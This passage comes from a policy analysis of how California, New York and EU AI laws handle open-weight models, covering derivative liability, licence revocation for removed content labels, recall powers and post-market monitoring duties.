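- If it had tested the model against hostile fine-tuning, taken sensible precautions and found no serious danger, it would have had a good defence, even though the attack later succeeded.
- If it had skipped the tests that the bill required, it could have faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the training computation's cost, or $15 million, plus damages. A later violation could have cost up to 30%, or $45 million.
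- If its tests had shown that the model would be a serious help to attackers and that no safeguard would survive fine-tuning, it would probably have been breaking the law by publishing at all.

The bill's definition of critical harm took account of marginal risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. If the attacker in the example had used the model only to summarise public manuals, the developer would have had a strong argument that the harm was excluded.

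The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted liability to people in exchange for access to a developer's products. A publisher of open weights could still have forbidden cyberattacks in its licence, but it could not have used the licence to escape liability for failing to test the model.

SB 1047 was supposed to settle who was responsible for altered models, but its rule on derivatives left a strange gap. The clause on fine-tuned derivatives referred to copies whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out copies altered for $5,000, even though this is the kind of cheap alteration that removes a model's refusals. The omission looks like a mistake, since the favourable summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version. A court might still have held the developer responsible on the ground that its original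 model had materially enabled the harm.

The Assembly committee had already doubted whether a developer could be responsible for all fine-tuning below the threshold. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). OpenAI had separately said that its models began to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, a model could start to change after fine-tuning on one 65-millionth of the amount of text used to train it. The original developer, however, remained responsible for models fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible", and its solution was to let regulators revise the threshold as evidence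 came in.

The bill's filing requirements could also have lasted longer for open-weight models. Developers would have had to file annual compliance statements while a covered model remained in public use, and to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Because a developer cannot withdraw published copies, it might have had to keep filing statements for as long as anybody used the model. A developer with a $100 million computing budget could probably afford to do so, but might reasonably resent filing statements for a model it had abandoned years before.

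### The open-source objections and the replies

By August some of the best-informed critics had stopped arguing about shutdown. Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint letter dated 8 August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. The letter does not mention the shutdown requirement. Its main complaint was that developers had to identify tests giving "reasonable assurance" that neither a model nor its derivatives would cause critical harm. The bill specified only that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

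The three organisations compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They wanted duties to depend on what each developer or deployer could feasibly do. They also objected to giving a proposed Frontier Model Division discretion over the computing threshold, and to a definition of open-source AI that excluded models with some restrictions on use.

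The legislature addressed several of these objections later that month. The final text replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and dropped both the definition of open-source AI and the Frontier Model Division. It gave another state agency the power to change the computing thresholds, but a board with a seat for the open-source community had to approve the agency's rules. The bill still required developers to consider derivatives in their tests.

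The word-processor comparison is a stronger objection to the bill's earlier wording than to its final wording. Nobody can give much assurance about what millions of strangers will do with a program, but taking reasonable care is easier because it concerns the developer's own conduct. A word processor also gives a blackmailer almost no more help than a pen would, whereas the bill applied only where a model contributed materially to a catastrophe.

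On liability, Wiener replied that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under negligence law, and he argued that the bill made this duty more specific. Anyone harmed by a model of any size could already try to sue its developer, while only the attorney general could enforce SB 1047's safety duties. He also pointed out that almost all open-source developers would face no requirements because they were not training models anywhere near the threshold. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both prominent in warning of catastrophic risks from AI, endorsed the bill.

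This is a good reply to the claim that the bill invented liability for misuse, but uncertainty remains. Under the final text, courts would have had to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it and how it compared with the plans of others developing similarly powerful models. If most of those developers hosted their models and ran classifiers on every request, a court might have asked why an open-weight developer had done less. It might instead have compared the developer with others that released their weights. No court had decided what reasonable care requires of someone who publishes the weights of a very capable model.

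Opponents expected developers to respond by keeping models closed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports a fear that companies such as Meta would keep their models closed to reduce liability, leaving none for start-ups that could not afford to train their own. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Wiener with concerns about unintended consequences for open-source models. After the final vote, MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted a critic who thought the bill could slow or stop open releases, or prevent developers from training open models.

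These predictions were plausible, but nobody could test them because the bill never took effect. A developer might have held back a model because it was dangerous, because testing cost too much, or because its lawyers could not say what care the law required. The law would have been working as intended only in the first case.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill chose its targets by the cost and size of a model. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. The message does not mention open-source models, derivatives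 or the shutdown requirement.

Some of this would be harder for open-weight developers. If California regulated small models that proved dangerous, it would reach many developers that SB 1047 did not cover. A rule based on where people use a model would put more of the burden on deployers, which can at least see how they use a downloaded copy.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He also mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation. The campaign by open-source advocates may have influenced him, but the message does not show that it did, or that he vetoed the bill to save open weights.

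### The state laws that followed

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to the Californian law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws keep the threshold of 10^26 operations but apply their heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

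| Duty | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown capability | For copies the developer controls | None | None |
| Monitoring of users | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
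| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | None | None; an earlier version had one |

An open-weight developer can meet SB 53's duties without keeping control of its model. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report when it releases a new model. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Its cybersecurity provision concerns "unreleased" weights, which a developer can protect until it publishes them. The deadline for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it, so the developer does not have to monitor every copy.

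The RAISE Act requires similar disclosures, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law makes a developer liable for harm simply because someone else's derivative caused it. Both penalise breaches such as failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or, for large developers, failing to follow their own framework. People can still sue developers for ordinary negligence. A separate California law on labelling AI-generated content does require some developers to revoke licences after release.

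The same distinctions apply to Illinois' SB 315. An open-weight developer can comply with an audit requirement if the auditor examines the developer's own tests and records, and with a reporting requirement if the requirement covers only incidents the developer learns of.

California and New York avoided most of the dispute about open weights by leaving out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases. That ban was also the provision that dealt most directly with a dangerous model whose copies nobody could recall. SB 53 requires a developer that discovers such a danger to follow its own published framework, but the state does not decide how much risk that framework may accept.

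## Licence revocation in California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires developers to put hidden labels in AI-generated pictures, video and sound. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. From 2 August 2026, the Act also required a developer to revoke the licence of anyone it knew had removed the labelling function from its model. SB 1000 replaced this duty with a milder one on 30 September 2026.

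Revocation in this Act means terminating a licence. The developer therefore needs the legal right to withdraw its permission, which the usual open-source licences do not reserve. It does not have to switch anything off, so it needs no technical control over copies on other people's machines.

### Hidden labels and the duty to revoke

Legislators wrote the Act in response to deepfakes. *SB 1000* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 June, gives the example of a company that lost $25.6 million in Hong Kong after scammers staged a video call with a fake chief financial officer. It also mentions a damning fake recording of a candidate that spread days before Slovakia's 2023 election.

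The Act's main remedy is the "latent disclosure", a label that people cannot see but software can read. It contains the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. SB 942 also required providers to offer users a visible label and a free tool for checking whether content came from the provider's system. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the Act's definition of a generative system includes text generators, but that the duties apply only to images, video and audio.

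SB 942 put these duties on anyone who produced a generative system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. In 2025, AB 853 postponed the start from 1 January 2026 to August 2026 (California Legislature, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2025). It also created duties for large online platforms, hosting platforms, and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

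The user threshold was hard to apply to open-weight models because nobody can count their users. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one copy might serve a thousand employees while another is never used.

A provider that licensed its system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the labelling function. If the provider knew that a licensee had removed the function, it had 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026), violators faced a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue. If a licensee kept using the system after losing the licence, they could seek a court order to stop the use, plus legal costs.

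These rules suit a company that licenses its model to a few dozen businesses, because it has a signed contract with each of them, knows whom to contact, and can reserve the right to terminate. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download usually has no such contract and does not know who most of the users are. The labels are also easy to turn off. In many image generators, a separate piece of code adds the label after the model has made the picture, and anyone with the files can delete that code.

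### What SB 1000 changed

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, proposed SB 1000 in 2026 to update it. The Senate passed the bill 33 to 1. Legislative analyses from May and June list no opponents, although three organisations supported the bill only if it was amended. The Assembly passed it after 19 August, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) reports that it took effect immediately, so developers newly covered by the Act got no time to prepare.

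The revocation rule changed between the June draft and the final text, which Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes in detail.

| | SB 942 | SB 1000, June draft | SB 1000, final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duties | Producers of public systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Producers of any public system | Producers of any public system |
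| Which licensees the provider must act against | Any it knows has removed the labelling function | Only an identifiable one | Only an identifiable one |
| What the provider must do | Revoke the licence within 96 hours | Terminate the licence within 72 hours | Terminate the licence or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it, including copies and modified versions | After a notice, restore compliance or stop using and sharing it within 96 hours, and report back |
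| Duty to monitor licensees | Not mentioned | Expressly none | Expressly none |

Removing the threshold closed a gap in SB 942, under which someone could strip the labels from a popular model, offer the result to a few thousand people, and have no labelling duties of their own. According to the Senate analysis, legislators wanted the duties to fall also on those who "download and modify open-source systems". Becker added that current labelling standards cost little to implement compared with developing a model. That is plausible for a company that has spent millions on training, but less so for a hobbyist who has fine-tuned somebody else's model for a few dollars. SB 1000 does reduce the hobbyist's costs by dropping the visible label and letting a provider direct users to a third party's checking tool instead of building and running one.

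The word "identifiable" means that a developer need not act against an anonymous downloader. It is less clear whether the word covers pseudonymous downloaders, because a developer can often message an account on a hosting platform without knowing whose it is. A court might decide that being able to reach someone is enough, since the final text mainly requires the developer to send a notice, although a username does not identify anybody in the ordinary sense of the word.

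A March draft cut the deadline for revoking a licence from 96 hours to 48, and the June draft raised it to 72. Three days is short for a volunteer who maintains a model at weekends. But the period begins only when the provider knows what the licensee has done, so an unread complaint would presumably not start it.

SB 1000 also states that a provider need not "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do with its system. Providers could not have carried out a duty to investigate copies on private machines. But tying duties to knowledge rewards ignorance, because a developer who reads complaints will acquire duties that one who ignores them may avoid. Legislators could have required developers to accept complaints at a public address without requiring them to monitor licensees.

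SB 942 required a licensee to stop using the system after revocation. Under the final text, a licensee who has received a notice and does not restore the labels must also stop making the system available, "including any copy or modified version" in Morrison Foerster's summary. The licensee therefore cannot repost the altered model under a new name. The ban does not cover people who have already downloaded the altered version, but any of them who modifies it and offers the result to the public in California now has a provider's duties too, however few users the model has.

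### The dispute over irrevocable licences

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for amendments while the bill still required revocation. GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers share code, explained that open-source licences are designed to be "perpetual and irrevocable" so that developers can safely build on, reuse and share code. For example, a hospital's scanning software may depend on a program that depends on six others, each by a different author. If any of those authors could withdraw permission, a dispute that didn't involve the hospital could affect its software.

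The coalition proposed that developers use a model's documentation to tell users about good labelling practice, and pointed out that a European code of practice on AI transparency accepts such notices from open-source developers. The comparison was a natural one for California, since the chairs of the European working group on labelling say in Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that the California law helped them draft their own rules and that the two are aligned.

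The coalition also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. The law in force covered those developers only if the modified system had more than a million users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, which made the argument correct. A legislator who wanted to drop revocation for the coalition's reason therefore had to accept extending the labelling duties to systems with fewer users.

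The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source software, disagreed. Its website has a template letter for Californians to send to their senators, which accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing" to oppose a law they dislike.

According to the letter, none of the companies releases an end-to-end generative AI system under an open-source licence. This claim doesn't cover releases of weights alone. Black Forest Labs has published the weights of its FLUX.1 schnell image model under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, but not the training data. The licence is just as irrevocable when it covers only weights, so the coalition's objection still applies, even if such a model perhaps should not be called open source.

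The letter also states, correctly, that the labelling rules do not contradict open-source licences. A licence that allows people to remove a function does not oblige them to, so someone can comply with both Apache 2.0 and the Act by leaving the labels on. However, the coalition complained about the revocation clause, not the labelling clause.

The Conservancy letter's remaining argument is that the GNU General Public License (GPL) already accounts for laws like California's, in section 7 of version 2 and section 12 of version 3. The GPL lets people alter and share a program but requires any altered versions they distribute to carry the same terms.

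The licence texts support the coalition on whether a developer can revoke a licence. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", subject to some conditions. For example, anyone who distributes a modified version must mark the files they changed, but no condition requires them to keep a labelling function. Version 3 of the GPL makes its permissions irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions, and removing a feature does not breach them. GitHub's description fits version 2 of the GPL and the MIT licence less exactly. Neither uses the word "irrevocable", so there is more room to argue about whether an author could withdraw the permission, but neither gives the author an express right to do so because somebody has removed a label.

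The two GPL sections that the Conservancy letter cites apply when somebody who wants to distribute a GPL program is also under a conflicting obligation, such as a court order. That obligation does not excuse them from the GPL. If they cannot meet both, then in the words of version 2, "you may not distribute the Program at all". The GPL therefore handles conflicting laws by requiring the distributor to stop, not by letting the original author revoke the licence of someone who has followed its terms.

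Suppose a law required everyone who distributed an image model to forbid recipients from altering its labelling code. The GPL does not let distributors add such a restriction, so they would have to stop distributing the model. This would be de facto exclusion, at least for models under the GPL, even though the licence had handled the conflict as intended.

The Conservancy's broader argument, that an open-source licence need not prevent California from regulating, is stronger. A copyright licence gives someone the copyright owner's permission but doesn't exempt them from other laws. Someone with an irrevocable licence to use a photo editor can still go to prison for using it to forge passports. California could therefore order a person to stop using an unlabelled model without asking the model's developer to revoke the licence.

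Revocation might still have helped, because once a licence has ended, the developer may be able to sue for copyright infringement or ask a website to take the copy down. But that assumes that copyright protects model weights, which is uncertain, and that the developer wants to spend time and money on enforcement.

A developer could also have avoided the conflict by choosing another licence. Some open-weight models already come with custom licences that forbid certain uses and allow termination for breach. A developer could have added a clause about labels to such a licence and published the weights as before. The June draft therefore threatened a common kind of licence more than open-weight release itself. That would still have been a loss. Companies can adopt Apache 2.0 without much thought because their lawyers already know it, but they have to read each custom licence. A new licence would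 also not have affected copies that people already held under the old one.

The final text removes most of the conflict, because a provider can now send a notice instead of terminating the licence. The provider must also tell licensees about their obligations under the Act when it licenses the system to them. With Apache 2.0, it can conveniently do this in a file called NOTICE that can accompany the work. Under the licence, the file's contents are "for informational purposes only and do not modify the License", so a developer can tell users what California requires without making it a condition of the licence. SB 1000 does not mention that file, but a clear notice beside the download would seem to serve the purpose.

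The final text is close to what the coalition wanted, but more demanding. The coalition would have accepted general advice in the documentation. The final text also requires a developer that knows of a violation to contact the person responsible and, if that person does not cooperate, report them to the attorney general. Some volunteers will dislike reporting their users, but an informed regulator can do more than a volunteer whose only means of enforcement is a licence that does not allow termination.

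### A volunteer, a stranger and a missing label

Suppose a volunteer publishes an image model under the Apache 2.0 licence, with code that labels every picture. A stranger downloads the model, deletes the labelling code and publishes the altered version under her own name. At 9 am on a Monday, the volunteer reads a convincing email reporting the change.

Under SB 942, the result depends on the number of users. If the volunteer's model has 40,000 a month, the volunteer has no duties under the Act and can delete the email. If it has more than a million, the volunteer must revoke the stranger's licence by 9 am on Friday, but Apache 2.0 provides no right to do so. If the volunteer does nothing for 30 days after the deadline, the penalty could reach

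30 days × $5,000 = $150,000.

The volunteer has probably broken the Act already, because Apache 2.0 does not require licensees to keep the labelling function. A court might count each day as a separate violation, which would add to the total.

Under the June draft, the number of users no longer matters. The volunteer with 40,000 users, who might have trained the model on a home computer, must terminate the stranger's authorisation by 9 am on Thursday. The volunteer could send her a message saying that her licence has ended, but she could reply, with some justification, that the licence is irrevocable. If a court agreed and decided that the message did not count as termination, the volunteer could again owe up to $150,000 for the 30 days after the deadline. If the stranger had been anonymous, the volunteer would have had no duty to terminate her licence or to find out who she was.

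Under the final text, the volunteer can comply by sending the stranger a notice by 9 am on Thursday. If she receives it then, she has until 9 am the following Monday to restore the labels or stop using and sharing the model, and to report which she has done. If she sends no report, or reports that she has done neither, the volunteer must tell the attorney general. The volunteer has then spent perhaps an hour over a week and owes no penalty. A volunteer who knew about the violation and did nothing could still face a penalty of $5,000 a day.

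The stranger is worse off than she was under SB 942. Because she has published an altered model, she probably counts as a provider, as legislators intended when they removed the threshold. Thirty days without labels could cost her $150,000 on top of anything she owes as a licensee. That figure assumes the maximum penalty and one violation a day, and a prosecutor might well prefer to spend public money suing a company that runs a deepfake website.

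If the stranger keeps the altered model on her laptop and uses it to make fake pictures of a neighbour, she does not count as a provider, because she has not offered a system to the public. She still has duties if the volunteer learns what she has done and sends her a notice, but the volunteer will probably never find out. None of the three texts does much about her, so the neighbour would have to rely on laws against harassment or fake intimate images, which apply whatever software she used.

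The final text also requires the volunteer's own labels to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", as Morrison Foerster puts it. This more naturally refers to the label in the finished picture than to the labelling function in the model. If it meant that nobody could disable the function, no developer could publish an image model's weights and comply, because anyone with the files can change the code. A mark embedded in the pixels may be very hard to remove from a picture, even if the user could have switched off the code that put it there. The duty to label also applies only as far as is technically feasible. If the requirement concerns the finished picture, the volunteer complies by publishing the model with a robust labelling method switched on.

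The $5,000 daily penalty also applies if the volunteer's labels are defective or there is no checking tool to direct people to. The final text largely removes the problem of an impossible duty, but it also creates ordinary compliance costs for thousands of small developers who had none before. Whether they can afford those costs will depend mostly on the quality and price of the shared labelling tools.

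### The separate duty on hosting platforms

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *AB 853* bars hosting platforms from knowingly offering a generative system that does not place the required labels. The rule applies to websites and apps that let people in California download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they charge. There is no minimum platform size, so the rule could apply to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face.

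A platform can comply with this rule because it controls its own listings. In the example above, someone could report the stranger's model to the platform hosting it, which could check the files and take them down. That would probably limit the spread of the altered version more than a dispute over the stranger's licence would.

The difficulty comes from the combination of SB 1000 and AB 853. When legislators passed AB 853, only systems with more than a million monthly users had to carry labels. SB 1000 removed that threshold, which greatly increased the number of models that a platform might have to exclude. The platform is in breach only if it acts knowingly, so it is protected when it doesn't know that a model lacks labels. It may be less protected once somebody has complained, or if the model's page advertises that the labels have been removed.

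A cautious platform might respond by requiring every upload to include a declaration of compliance, or by blocking Californians from models it has not checked. Either measure would burden developers who had done nothing wrong. Platforms already differ a good deal in how they handle harmful models, so some would have to change more than others.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to a bare file of weights. If separate code adds the labels, a developer might publish the weights on one website and the code on another, and the first website would then be offering a file that could produce unlabelled pictures. It would be sensible to judge the model together with the software that its developer supplies for running it. Other techniques train the model itself to mark its pictures, so the weights do the labelling, although fine-tuning may weaken it. The Act does not require text generators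 to label their output, so a platform should be able to go on hosting them.

### The age-signal law

California had made a similar mistake with AB 1043, the law on users' ages that Slater cited, which also required operating systems to pass an age signal to apps. Legislators responded with AB 1856, which exempted people who distribute software under open licences.

Legislators did not give open-weight developers the same exemption in SB 1000. Those developers must still label their models' output, and the final text only replaces revocation, which their licences may not allow, with a step they can take. The difference makes sense because an operating system without an account page has no obvious place to ask for the user's age, whereas the developer of an image model can include labelling code under any licence. An exemption for open licences would also have let a company avoid the labelling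 rules by publishing its model under one, and excused people who strip the labels from an open model and republish it.

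## Monitoring and recall under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under an open licence from some of its documentation requirements, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the model's dangers for as long as people use it, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can ask the developer to withdraw or recall it.

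The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the rules began, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

None of these rules requires a developer to monitor every copy of its model or be able to disable them all, so the first premise of the exclusion argument is false. The Act could still keep some open weights off the market, because the developer of a very dangerous model may be unable to publish the weights while keeping the risk acceptable. Supporters of an equal safety standard would want that result.

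### The exemption and where it ends

The Act puts its duties on the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the European market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer who uploads weights to someone else's repository is the provider. The Act can cover free downloads, but only if the model is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which may exclude pure hobbyists. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many operations.

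*Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into products, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties do not apply if the provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The two copyright-related duties still apply, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

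The exemption does not affect monitoring, because below the systemic-risk level Article 53 does not require any provider to monitor users, whether the provider hosts its model or publishes the weights.

Many open-weight licences do not qualify for the exemption anyway. The guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, charge for it, or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences would seem to fail because they require extra permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. However, a licence may include proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. A provider may also verify who downloads the model, if it does not discriminate unfairly by country of origin and uses the personal data only for security. A developer could therefore keep the exemption while knowing who its licensees are and having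 a breach to cite when one of them misuses the model, neither of which Apache 2.0 provides for.

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros, so the threshold exempts most volunteers but not well-funded start-ups. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

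A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot do so by pointing to its safeguards, since the Commission's position is that these reduce a systemic risk without changing the model's classification. This comparison with the most advanced models creates a problem for open-weight models, which tend to trail the leading hosted models by some months. A provider might argue that its model no longer belongs in the class because newer models have surpassed it, even though it can do whatever made last year's leaders dangerous. A model that is good enough to help a novice with a virus remains so after better models are released. The Commission could reject the provider's argument, or designate the model on other grounds such as its reach.

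The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives their providers four additional duties. They must test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The systemic risks include those that arise from the model's use, and the article makes no exception for use by other people on their own machines.

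### What a recall could reach

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". Before asking for safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model and find serious, substantiated grounds for concern. The clause on recall does not repeat that condition and is not limited to models with systemic risk.

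Under the Act, this is a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes the request, its AI Office, which supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk in some other way, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

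This process is more orderly than the one that shut down Claude Fable 5, where the order took effect at once. According to a recital in the Act (Springlex, 2024), providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on product supervision. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before a decision, although the authorities can shorten that in an emergency.

The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, meaning finished products, but the definitions are a reasonable guide to what the words mean for models. A withdrawal is a measure to stop further supply, while a recall is a measure to get the product back, take it out of service or disable it. To comply with a withdrawal, a publisher of open weights can end its own supply by deleting its download page, but it can make only a partial attempt at a recall.

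Suppose the Commission evaluates an open-weight model with three million downloads, finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and asks for a recall. The provider could take down the weights, switch off its own hosted version and warn the customers it knows. It could also ask Hugging Face to remove copies and derivatives, and cloud companies to stop serving the model. These steps would slow the model's spread, but existing copies would still work. Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission would need other legal powers to make a platform or cloud company cooperate.

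Changing the licence would add little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for a Brussels think tank, cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. A provider outside Europe might also ignore the Commission. The Act requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in the EU, but collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult.

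A provider probably would not break the law merely by failing to retrieve every copy. The Act defines recall by a measure's aim, and it is hard to see how an impossible demand could be "appropriate". The recall power is therefore not a technical requirement that only hosted models can meet. For the same reason, it offers little protection once a dangerous model has spread.

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public case of the Commission requesting a withdrawal or recall. The Commission has had this power for only two months, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how willing it is to act.

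### Monitoring under the Code of Practice

The Act leaves much of the detail to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted and providers can choose whether to sign. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, while other providers must show in other ways that they comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

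Measure 3.5 of the chapter requires "appropriate post-market monitoring" (monitoring after release) and lists eleven example methods. Signatories must take the examples into account but need not use them all. The table groups related methods.

| Method in the Code | Does it need server logs? | What a publisher of open weights can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User feedback, anonymous reporting channels and incident forms | No | Put a form and an address beside the download |
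| Bug bounties | No | Pay outsiders who find faults, and correct them in the next version |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | No | Let anyone test the weights directly |
| Regular talks with people the model affects | No | The same as any other developer |
| Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media | No | Look for altered copies and signs of misuse |
| Support for outside scientific study | No | Offer researchers help and computing power, since they already have the weights |
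| Information on breaches of use restrictions | Partly | Collect breaches that people report or that happen in public |
| Logging and analysis of inputs and outputs | Yes | Do this on its own hosted service, and look for watermarks in public outputs |
| Watching reasoning that outsiders cannot see | Yes | Nothing, but the Code's example is a model whose weights are not public |

Eight of the eleven methods need no logs. The Code also requires signatories that offer products built on their own model to monitor the model in those products. A signatory that publishes a model's weights and also runs a chatbot on that model must therefore monitor the chatbot, but need not monitor copies that other people run on their own computers. Critics of the exclusion argument ask legislators to make this same distinction.

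The methods that need no logs are also less informative. A developer can quickly find a copy of its model that somebody has uploaded and advertised as having its refusals removed. But a search of public forums will probably find nothing if somebody keeps such a copy private and uses it to attack organisations, as GTG-1002 used Claude to attack about thirty. A developer could therefore satisfy Measure 3.5 without knowing about the most harmful uses of its model.

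Signatories must usually also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where that exists, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing weights is one way to do this. A publisher that has privately kept a version that never learned to refuse requests may have to give evaluators access to that too, though they could make something similar by fine-tuning the public one.

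Reporting deadlines run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. Suppose a publisher reads on 1 March that attackers used its model to cause a serious and irreversible failure of a regional power network. It must send the AI Office a first report by 3 March, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. (The first report is due within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.) The final report should include the inputs that the attackers gave the model. A hosting company could look these up, but the publisher would depend on the police finding the attackers' computer. The Code allows for this by asking signatories for information only "to the best of their knowledge".

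Awareness of an incident triggers signatories' duties, but signatories must also look for incidents. They have to review sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and tell users and companies that alter the model how to report problems. California's SB 1000, by contrast, expressly frees providers from any duty to investigate their licensees. The EU approach leaves developers less room to avoid duties by staying unaware of incidents.

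The Code puts heavier demands on publishers before release. Signatories may proceed only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for people switching off the safeguards and for later improvements to the model. The safeguards must be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". A filter on a company's server that is adequate for a hosted model may be useless once the weights are published. The Code suggests filtering the training data, or holding back the weights while vetted users try the model, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

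These requirements could rule out an open-weight model that a monitoring duty would allow. If a model could help start an epidemic and its best protection were today's tamper-resistant training, which a little fine-tuning defeats, its developer could hardly call the risk of publishing it acceptable. But a model whose weights contained nothing especially dangerous would not need such protection, and its developer could publish it without seeing users' requests.

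Measure 4.2 requires signatories to withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks later become unacceptable. A publisher of open weights knows that it could not do this effectively, so a sensible reading of the Code would require a larger safety margin for open weights than for hosted models. The Code does not set the size of that margin. Signatories choose their own risk criteria and justify them to the AI Office, so the margin depends largely on whether it is willing to reject a weak justification.

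Under the security rules, a signatory must protect a model's weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them. It does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one already available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original model. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened".

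A common approximation for training is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

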